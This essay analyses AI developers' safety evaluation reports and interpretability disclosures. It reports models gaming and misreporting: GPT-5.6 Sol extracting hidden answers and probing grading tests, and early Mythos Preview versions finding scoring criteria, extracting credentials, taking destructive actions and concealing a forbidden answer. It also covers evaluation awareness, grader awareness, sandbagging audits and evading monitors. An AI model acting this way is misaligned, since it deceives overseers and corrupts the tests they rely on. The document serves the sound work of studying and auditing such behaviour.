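*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Zach Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives examples of how much a model's score can depend on the tester's effort. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, a difference ten times as large as the one Anthropic found between the two models, though Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. On one set of hacking tasks, other researchers repeated Meta's tests with better elicitation, and the model's score rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman adds that the model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests couldn't show that.

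The number of attempts alone can greatly change a test score. A model that solves a task 10 per cent of the time has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries, and someone who can recognise a correct answer needs only one correct answer. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then later recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts.

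Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked and says that public information doesn't permit a systematic analysis. The examples can't show how badly companies elicit their models' capabilities on average, but they do show that readers can't interpret a score without knowing how the testers got it.

Elicitation can also make a model look too capable. Testers who keep adjusting their prompts on the same questions they later report may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends tuning on one part of a test and reporting results from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final result. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that includes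 the American and British institutes. Under the guidance, testers should also record whether safeguards were on and which settings they tried and discarded. It is written for outside evaluators and deals mostly with automated ability tests, leaving tendency tests, red-teaming and uplift trials for possible later guidance.

### The same runs, three different results

The result can depend on the scoring rule, even when the runs are identical. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks the model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it added code to its intermediate submissions to reveal the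 hidden tests METR would use to grade it.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and at 270 hours it can do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If a developer published any of these figures without the scoring rule, the figure would be true, but nobody could compare it with a rival's.

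None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a human eight hours or more.

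METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art, but based this mainly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader who saw only the headline number would not have known this.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer runs a tendency test 100 times and the model never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

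(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 100 trials the bound is about 3 per cent. A model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time would still pass all 100 trials about one time in twenty. If it then handled a million similar requests a day, it would misbehave about 30,000 times a day. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

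This makes "we found no failures" a poor basis for comparing companies. A rival that finds 20 failures in 10,000 trials has much better evidence that its model is safe, because the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent, a tenth of the bound for the developer that found none.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A hundred repeats of one scenario mostly show how the model behaves in that scenario, so a report should give the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of runs.

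Evaluation awareness undermines the second assumption, because a model may behave well only when it detects that it is being tested. If such a model detects the test in 90 of the 100 trials, only the other 10 provide evidence about how it behaves when it does not detect a test. The upper bound on its failure rate when it does not detect a test is then about 26 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

Testers usually don't know how many trials the model recognised as tests. They can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting these remarks alongside the results. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the network describes measuring this unstated recognition as an open line of research. Anthropic has tried to measure it using interpretability, by examining models'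 internal activations.

A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens good results more than bad ones. If a model misbehaves even though it has probably noticed the test, the developer has still learned something, although the model may just have been playing along with an obviously artificial scenario. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults somewhat reassuring. Because OpenAI had detected and reported overt cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour, METR thought OpenAI would probably also notice worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. This argument is plausible, but it makes comparing companies even harder, since a fall in reported misbehaviour could mean that models are behaving better or that they are evading detection.

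### Do the reports support their conclusions?

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that were already among the most open. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report earned at least partial credit. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Scores for individual tests were lower. The Gemini report got at least partial credit on no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, and the Claude report on no more than 11 of 23.

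The missing information could change how a reader interprets the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison is imperfect because the humans took a harder version of the test, but readers still learn more from a rough human baseline than from the scores of older models.

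On his website, AISafetyClaims.org, Stein-Perlman reviewed reports by the same companies and found that the results mostly didn't support the conclusions. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but o3 matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on three of its four biological tests. OpenAI didn't explain why it thought o3 couldn't yet provide that help, or what score would have shown that it could. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had similar gaps in their biological reports.

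OpenAI might reply that these tests are much easier than laboratory work, so even an expert-level score doesn't show that a model is dangerous. That may well be true, but then the scores can't show that the model is safe either, and the report should explain what other evidence does.

The companies soon stopped relying on this argument. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* records that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities and that safeguards would prevent misuse. This position is more honest, but it makes their safety claims depend on red-teaming and security, which STREAM doesn't cover. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold if it has already put the matching safeguards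 in place.

The study by the Norwegian research institute Simula is the closest thing to a 2026 successor to these reviews. Its researchers compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings the public can't use. They also thought Anthropic had given a reassuring summary of evidence that the model had got worse in some respects, including resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) and the handling of self-harm. They found a comparable pattern in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

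Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. But it found that Anthropic had stopped publishing some details on contamination. A longer card can therefore omit information that earlier cards included, and readers have to compare successive cards to find what was removed.

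In 2025, the main complaint was that companies didn't explain how their test scores supported their conclusions. For the most capable models, the scores are now also weaker evidence, which better reporting can't fix. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic admits that the model scores close to the maximum on many of its most concrete tests. The company increasingly relies on noisy performance trends and its staff's subjective impressions of the model.

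### When is a model released?

Developers have sometimes released a model first and published the safety report later, or not at all. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a technical safety report. Google later published a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version that Reed and colleagues studied is dated 27 June 2025, too late for anyone deciding that spring whether to use the model.

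SB 53 requires developers to publish the report by the time the model is released, so a delay like Google's would now probably break the law. But whether a report is late depends on what counts as a release, which has become unclear, as Claude Mythos Preview shows.

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable. It was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first review of this kind, to make sure the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems before staff used an early version widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. By then, it had decided not to make the model generally available because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It offered access only to selected partners for defensive work.

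If "release" means general availability, the model was not released and every test was a pre-release test. If it means that anyone outside Anthropic has access, the model was released when partners got access in April, and the six weeks of internal use before that count as pre-release. Both definitions miss the start of internal use, when the risk inside Anthropic began. The relevant test for that risk was the 24-hour review, which was far shorter than the testing described in the rest of the card. Anthropic also writes that it found some problems in its safety processes only after using the model internally, and that it discovered late in the evaluation that it had been at risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

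Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a long report on a model it was withholding from the public. A company that cared only about its reputation could have kept quiet about the review and the problems. OpenAI also published a card before general availability, in June 2026, when it gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). But such cards follow a launch, even if only a limited one, so they don't inform the public when staff first start using a model.

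METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that developers should at least test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It has since tried out assessments that don't depend on a release. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, along with non-public information on how they used and monitored those models.

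### Reporting on internal use

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues object that neither specifies what information about it a developer should disclose or make public. They propose a list of questions in four categories:

- capabilities: how internal models relate to the public ones, how they score on tests of AI research ability, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to running them
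- usage: which tasks they do, whether they typically work for seconds or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- safety measures: how the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors
- governance: which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and what happens when a model behaves in a worrying way

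Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use the same model. Earlier work, including *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), had limited the term to models available only inside the company. The broader definition makes more sense for safety, because a model that helps to train its successor can do the same damage whether or not the public has access to it. It also means the duty to report wouldn't end on release day. Charnock and colleagues suggest updating the benchmark scores with every major internal model update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner.

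They consider several objections. Details about computing could reveal a company's strategy or push rivals to speed up their own automation of AI research. Descriptions of monitoring could help attackers or a misaligned model evade it. They propose that companies publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. Like the confidential filings under SB 53, this would help oversight more than it would help the public compare companies.

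Reputation is a harder problem, because a developer that truthfully reported that its models worked for days with little supervision would invite criticism that a silent rival would escape. Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries can't fully remove this worry, but argue that developers themselves benefit from identifying such practices before they cause a serious incident. That is a good reason for a company to look for these practices, but it can do so without publishing what it finds.

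## What counts as using interpretability before release

Amodei's proposal concerns how companies use interpretability "to test models before release". A developer does this when it applies interpretability methods to a model it may release, as part of judging that model. This excludes a lot of interpretability research, such as papers about older models. It also excludes reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because that text is output and the method has to use the model's activations or weights.

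### How the methods work

When a model processes text, each layer computes a vector *h*, a long list of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word). Most of the methods assume that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors.

A linear probe measures how far an activation points in one such direction. To build one, researchers write two sets of prompts that differ only in the concept they care about, record the activations for each set, and subtract the averages:

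*w* = (average *h* with the concept) − (average *h* without it)

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and *b* is a constant that sets the zero point. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), then *w* is (2, 0). With *b* = 0, an activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5 and one of (1, 4) scores 2, so the first is closer to the concept. Researchers can also find *w* by training a classifier. Either way, the result depends heavily on the prompts. If the prompts about testing are also more formal than the others, the probe may partly measure formality.

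Researchers have to choose a concept before using a probe, but a sparse autoencoder finds features without one being chosen in advance. Researchers then work out what each feature means, largely by looking at the texts that activate it most, so a label such as "strategic manipulation" is their interpretation. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

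Researchers use attribution to estimate which features mattered for a particular output. They calculate how much the output would change if a feature became slightly stronger or weaker. They can also link features into a graph that shows how one leads to another, as in Amodei's example of Dallas, Texas and Austin.

Steering, the technique behind the Golden Gate Bridge example, changes the activation while the model is running:

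*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *v* is the direction of the concept and *α* is the strength. A positive *α* adds the concept and a negative one suppresses it. In the example above, steering with *v* = (2, 0) and *α* = −0.5 moves (2.5, 4) to (1.5, 4), which lowers the probe's score from 5 to 3. Unlike a probe, steering can show that a direction affects behaviour. But almost any push might change a model's behaviour a little, so Anthropic also steers with meaningless directions, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". When it suppressed evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, each push was about a tenth of the typical size of an activation, which was roughly the largest push possible before the model's output noticeably degraded.

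The newest method turns activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes two models trained together. The first, the activation verbalizer, puts an activation into words. The second reconstructs the activation from that description alone, and the pair scores higher the closer the reconstruction is to the original. Researchers can read the descriptions without having to guess in advance which concept to look for. The descriptions can include made-up details, though, so Anthropic relies mainly on concepts that recur in the descriptions across several tokens.

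### Anthropic's first disclosures

Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, reported experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, published two months later, had several sections on interpretability. Anthropic again suppressed evaluation awareness, tried "model diffing" (comparing the internals of different models), and monitored features while investigating cases where the model deceived people by leaving things out.

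In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had "experimented with" interpretability methods in its alignment assessment, including attribution graphs and an early version of the verbalizer. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic as saying in the card that the model mentioned less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, but that this improvement was hard to interpret. Other analyses suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it, which is why a developer might want interpretability methods.

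### What Anthropic found in Mythos Preview

The Mythos Preview card has more than 30 pages on the model's internals. The broadest exercise was a search through transcripts from post-training. Anthropic picked out features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend). It then sampled transcripts, recorded each feature's highest activation in each one, and flagged any transcript in the top 1 per cent relative to a reference set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed the uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. Staff then read the most worrying groups.

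In one of these transcripts, the model searched the file system for the criteria for scoring its work, and found them. In another, it had to delete some files, but a bug in the training task meant it had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature that Anthropic labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated while the model considered this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong might teach it to ignore restrictions more generally. Someone who read only the transcript would probably have thought the workaround was sensible.

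Anthropic also investigated why early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked them to delete. It cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step, steered the model in different directions, and let it continue. Steering toward calm and relaxation made destructive actions more common, while steering toward frustration and paranoia made them rarer. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions push the model to act at once and negative ones make it stop and think.

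Another steering result shows that such experiments are easy to misread. The model had been asked to sign and submit a code change without the necessary credentials, and had tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. When Anthropic suppressed a feature for "unsafe and risky code", the model stopped searching for credentials and did the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model also searched less, but because it now called the task unsafe and refused to continue. A developer that reported only one half of this experiment could make the feature look like either a cause of the behaviour or a protection against it.

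In a few rare cases, early versions covered up what they had done. One was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It came across the answer through a search that was too broad and submitted it without saying so. It also widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. None of the worrying features was active during the search, which suggests that the model found the answer by accident. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion activated only after the answer appeared. In this case the transcript already showed the cover-up, because the model had written out its plan to look plausible. The internal evidence mainly helped to distinguish the accident from the cover-up.

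The methods were less useful for explaining where the bad behaviour came from. Cheating on tasks and overeagerness increased during post-training, but Anthropic struggled to trace the changes to particular features. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data worked better. It found examples that rewarded very similar behaviour.

### How often did the model recognise a test?

Anthropic used the verbalizer to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic took conversations from its automated behavioural audit, removed those that openly mentioned evaluation, and applied the verbalizer at the point just before each of the model's replies. A grader then checked the verbalizer's descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness.

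Of the model's turns, 83.0 per cent showed no sign that it thought it was being tested, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous, and 7.6 per cent showed some sign. In most of these last turns, the model didn't mention being tested. In one conversation, for instance, someone asked the model to buy weapons-grade uranium on a fictional darknet market. The model refused and wrote about the real dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

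As a check, Anthropic applied the method to 465 transcripts of its own staff using the model for coding. Seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3 per cent, showed signs of unspoken awareness of being tested. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer reports such awareness regardless of the transcript, although Anthropic notes that false alarms might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

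The headline figure depends on whether it counts turns, conversations or whole investigations. About 29 per cent of conversations contained some unspoken awareness. So did a majority of investigations, each of which can include several conversations, though this is partly because some investigations end with an open discussion of the test. As with METR's three time horizons, such a figure is of little use for comparing companies unless each company says what it counted.

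Anthropic then tested whether this awareness affected the model's behaviour. On an early version of the model, it suppressed three related directions for recognising a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved somewhat more, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. It still misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 did without steering, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. This suggests that awareness made the model look only slightly better behaved than it was. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had repeated the experiment on the final version.

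### Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, for a small group of partners. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless actions to reach a user's goal, and that its internals indicate awareness that these actions cross a line.

A larger part of the white-box work concerned "grader awareness", meaning signs that the model is thinking about who or what scores its work. Anthropic found that grader awareness grew during the training of a slightly different version of the model, mainly in coding tasks where the grader was another AI model that could be exploited. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer cases than the verbalizer did.

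When Anthropic suppressed grader awareness in these tasks, the model less often announced that it was following instructions, drew attention to its own good conduct, or presented minor decisions as judgment calls. Its training reward also fell. The model had apparently learned to write some of its messages for the grader. Anthropic saw no serious rise in misbehaviour and wasn't concerned by the finding, but said developers should monitor grader awareness because it could affect how training carries over to real use.

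Anthropic compared three methods of measuring evaluation awareness. It used probes, the verbalizer, and a black-box method of asking the model afterwards how likely the conversation was to be a test. To get a probe score for a transcript, it sampled 300 tokens and took the highest score on each of three probes. It then calculated how far each of these scores was from the average for real internal use, and averaged the three distances.

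The methods agreed only weakly. In audit scenarios built from real coding sessions, the probes gave about the same scores as for real use, while the verbalizer and the follow-up question showed much more awareness. If Anthropic had published only the probe scores, it would have appeared to have made these tests realistic. But all the methods found more awareness in more suspicious scenarios, so they probably measure something real. Anthropic says the disagreement may mean that evaluation awareness has several aspects, or that the measurements are flawed.

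Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) highlights the model's record scores on the automated behavioural audit, which Anthropic calls "the most comprehensive alignment test we run". That audit examines behaviour, so the main evidence Anthropic offers customers is black-box. This emphasis doesn't show how much Anthropic examined the model's internals or how much weight it gave to what it saw.

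### A ladder of use

Since "we used interpretability" can mean so many things, it helps to separate five levels.

| Level | What the developer does | What would show it | Disclosed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Has an interpretability research team | Published research | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| (b) | Runs the methods on the release candidate | Which version it examined, and how | Mythos Preview, mostly on early versions |
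| (c) | Publishes the findings | Results, including failures | Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 |
| (d) | Changes training or safeguards because of them | The finding and the change | Mythos Preview, without much detail |
| (e) | Makes release depend on them | A result, fixed in advance, that would stop the release | Mythos Preview card names no such result |

The ladder is better for rating models than companies, because a developer can examine one model closely and rush the next. Even for a single model, the levels don't always come in order. A developer might find a problem through a probe, fix it and publish nothing, which would put the model at (d) without (c). A company without a research team could hire outsiders to do (b).

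Mythos Preview clearly reaches (c). It is less clear whether it fully meets (b), because Anthropic did much of the work on early versions and warns that they may not behave like the final one. Excluding all such work would be too strict, since problems are easier to fix before training ends. A sensible rule would count work on early versions if the developer says which version it examined and repeats the most important checks on the final model.

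There is some evidence for (d). Anthropic writes that it sometimes dealt with training problems it found by searching the transcripts, but gives few specifics. It also says it never used feature activations directly as a training signal. Doing so would have spoiled them as a check, much as training on a hidden test set spoils the test. Fixing a faulty training task carries less of that risk. So (d) can be better or worse than (c), depending on how the developer uses the finding.

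The case for (e) is weak. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking abilities, and says the decision didn't follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Opus 4.5 doesn't support (e) either, because its safety level depended on a report about the model's capabilities, a critique by a second team, and a decision by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

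Mythos 5 comes closer. Anthropic gives four reasons for being fairly confident that it can test the model for major alignment problems:

- it has realistic data from its own internal use
- earlier models behaved in the real world much as its tests had predicted
- white-box methods let it interfere with the model's thoughts about being tested, and behaviour changed little
- more speculatively, real situations with very high stakes might also make the model suspect a test

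Interpretability is thus one of four reasons for trusting the tests, but it is still some way from being a condition of release. To reach (e), a developer would have to state a rule beforehand, such as "we won't release the model if suppressing evaluation awareness raises serious deception above 1 per cent", and then keep to it. Because the methods are so new, few developers would want to commit to such a threshold, and it isn't clear that they should.

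Later events also suggest that other evidence weighs more. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its card for Claude Fable 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Hard cases

A company with 100 interpretability researchers who publish excellent papers but never examine a model that is about to be released would stay at (a). If a law required companies to describe their interpretability work, this company could fill many pages and look better than a rival with three researchers who check every release. Amodei avoids this problem by asking about tests before release. The research may still make models safer, for instance by leading to better training methods or giving other companies useful tools, but a customer learns nothing from it about the particular model on sale.

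A second company uses probes only to monitor models after release, for example to detect requests for help with weapons. It also stays at (a), although its probes may prevent more harm than a long chapter in a system card. The ladder covers only one use of interpretability, and a low place on it doesn't mean a company is careless. If the company tests the probes before release to see how many dangerous requests they catch, it should report that as a safeguard test, because the test evaluates the probes and doesn't explain how the model works.

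Fable 5 is a real case of this. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original system card on requests for help with building rival frontier models. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less effective at such work without telling the user, using methods that included steering vectors. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After strong criticism, the company announced within 48 hours that these requests would visibly go to an older model instead. Steering a customer's model to make it less useful uses the same formula as steering a test model to see what happens, but it provides no evidence about whether the model is safe. A disclosure rule should therefore require developers to disclose both which method they used and what they used it to find out.

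It makes sense to count the verbalizer as interpretability, provided the developer names the method, because it reads activations and can reveal things the model doesn't write. A strict definition might exclude it because it describes what an activation represents without showing how the model computed it, which is why Anthropic calls it "non-mechanistic". Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test addresses the same question, but is a black-box test because it uses only the model's answer.

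### Other developers

All the white-box findings described so far come from Anthropic, so they can't show that it does more than OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong at least at (a). In 2024, OpenAI published research on sparse autoencoders for GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released a large set of them for its open Gemma 2 models. Outsiders can't tell from either project whether the company examines its release candidates. Placing either company higher, or placing Meta or xAI at all, would require knowing what it did with a particular model before releasing it.

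The length of a system card is a poor guide to whether the developer examined the model's internals. In *GPT 5.5* (April 2026), thezvi called OpenAI's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones. Even if that complaint is fair, OpenAI could have examined the model's internals and kept the results private. When a card doesn't mention internals, a reader can't tell whether the company did no such work, found nothing interesting, or found something it preferred not to publish.

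A disclosed case therefore sets only a minimum. Anthropic's card shows that Mythos Preview reached at least (c), while a company that discloses nothing could be anywhere on the ladder. A short mandatory disclosure would help more than a longer voluntary card. Each company would state whether it examined the internals of the model it is releasing, which version it examined, which methods it used, and whether anything changed as a result. A company that had done nothing could answer in one word, and outsiders could then tell it apart from a company that did the work but didn't report it.

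### Does the rule favour Anthropic?

Given Anthropic's stake in interpretability, a rival could reasonably complain that the company wants the law to require disclosures about the subject in which it expects to do best. If a disclosure form has a box for interpretability but none for realistic tests, outside red-teaming or close monitoring after release, a rival that invests in those methods would look negligent even if its approach works better. Using interpretability could also become an obligation over time if regulators came to count it among the "industry-consensus best practices" that the state laws mention.

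Defenders of the proposal can reply that disclosure doesn't require anyone to use interpretability, since a company can write "none" and explain why it prefers other methods. Anthropic would also have to disclose findings that embarrass it, as it did with the cover-ups in early versions of Mythos Preview. And a proposal can be right even if its author benefits. Thezvi takes a similar view of Anthropic's refusal to let Fable 5 help rivals build frontier models. He thinks the company may have both competitive and safety motives, but that its reasons are still legitimate.

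The reply is right that the rule creates no legal duty to use interpretability, but it dismisses the pressure to do so too quickly. Amodei wants disclosure to start a race to the top, which can happen only if a company that writes "none" loses some standing with customers, staff or regulators. Supporters can't consistently claim both that the rule will push companies towards interpretability and that it leaves them entirely free to ignore it.

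A more neutral rule would start from the problem interpretability is supposed to solve. It could require each developer to say what evidence it has that its model behaves the same in real use as in tests. Anthropic's four reasons for trusting its tests of Mythos 5 would all answer that question, and only one involves the model's internals. A rival could answer with realistic test data or records from earlier releases. A broad question invites vague answers, so lawmakers could add the short factual question about internals as one item among several. Anthropic would probably still have the most to write under that item, but its rivals would have the same chance to describe the methods they consider better.

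## What an interpretability result shows about a model

An interpretability result can support three different claims: that a model represents a concept, that this representation causes some behaviour, or that the model lacks a dangerous trait. Most interpretability findings in Anthropic's system cards concern representation or causation. Customers and regulators mostly want assurance that a model lacks a dangerous trait, which is much harder to establish.

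### The evidence each claim needs

A model represents a concept if someone can read the concept off its activations. To show this, researchers need a probe or feature that still picks out the concept on prompts unlike the ones they built it with. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for features that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. Even a sound detector shows only that the information is there. For example, a model summarising a crime novel has to represent lying even though it isn't lying to anyone.

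To show that an activation causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the activation, see whether the behaviour changes, and compare the effect with that of a meaningless change of the same size. They need this experiment because a model can represent something without using it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, of which at most four mattered. Most of the interpretability tools it tested mainly picked up which pieces of information were present and their values. This correctly describes what the model represents, but gives little indication of what drove the decision.

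Steering a model can also create the evidence it is supposed to uncover. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) steered models towards honesty so that they would admit to hidden flaws, and the models often admitted to flaws they didn't have.

A developer can show that a concept is present by finding it once, but to show that a trait is absent it must rule out every form the trait could take, on every input the model might receive. Interpretability tools are far from thorough enough to do this. If Amodei's guess of a billion concepts is right, the 30 million features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet are about 3 per cent of the model's concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known in advance, and they recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

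Nobody can check every feature and input, so in practice the evidence that a model lacks a trait has to be statistical. A developer would need to know how often its method detects the trait in models that have it, and how often it gives a false positive in models that don't.

### A concept the sparse autoencoder missed

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with a jailbreak. They chose this task because people care about it for reasons other than interpretability. Using a version of Google's open model Gemma 2, they trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. One detector was an ordinary linear probe, and the others could use only a few of the autoencoder's features.

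The linear probe would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.9 per cent of the time on the unfamiliar examples. Detectors based on a single feature couldn't even fit the training data. Detectors using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

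The team had expected the opposite, because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less room to learn accidental patterns. They suggest, among other explanations, that "harmful intent" may not be a simple concept inside the model, or that the autoencoder may have learned it badly. Whichever is right, a developer that searched the features for harmful intent and found no good match would have been wrong to conclude that the information was absent from the model.

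Smith and colleagues then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they didn't call the method useless, since it had found the question marks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a paper from the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a similar conclusion. It reports that adding autoencoders to other kinds of probe didn't produce consistent gains, and that simpler methods could do the debugging too.

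Defenders of sparse autoencoders can fairly object that this task suits probes, because the team already knew which concept it wanted. Autoencoders can also find things nobody thought to look for, which is roughly how Anthropic used them to search Mythos Preview's training transcripts. That ability is a reason to use autoencoders to discover problems, but not to trust them when they find nothing.

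### Searching for a planted objective

The usual way to measure detection is an auditing game, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it. The best-known game is by Marks and colleagues (2025), and it seems to be the one Amodei described in his essay. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planted objective was to please the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. The group that planted it had also trained the model to conceal it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams looking for the objective found it, and sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that helped.

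This is good evidence that people can find a hidden objective, but we can't estimate from it precisely how often they would. If the four teams count as independent trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. The teams also had only one flaw to find.

A later game included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do. The researchers came from Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. The auditors, called the blue team, had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging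 by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes.

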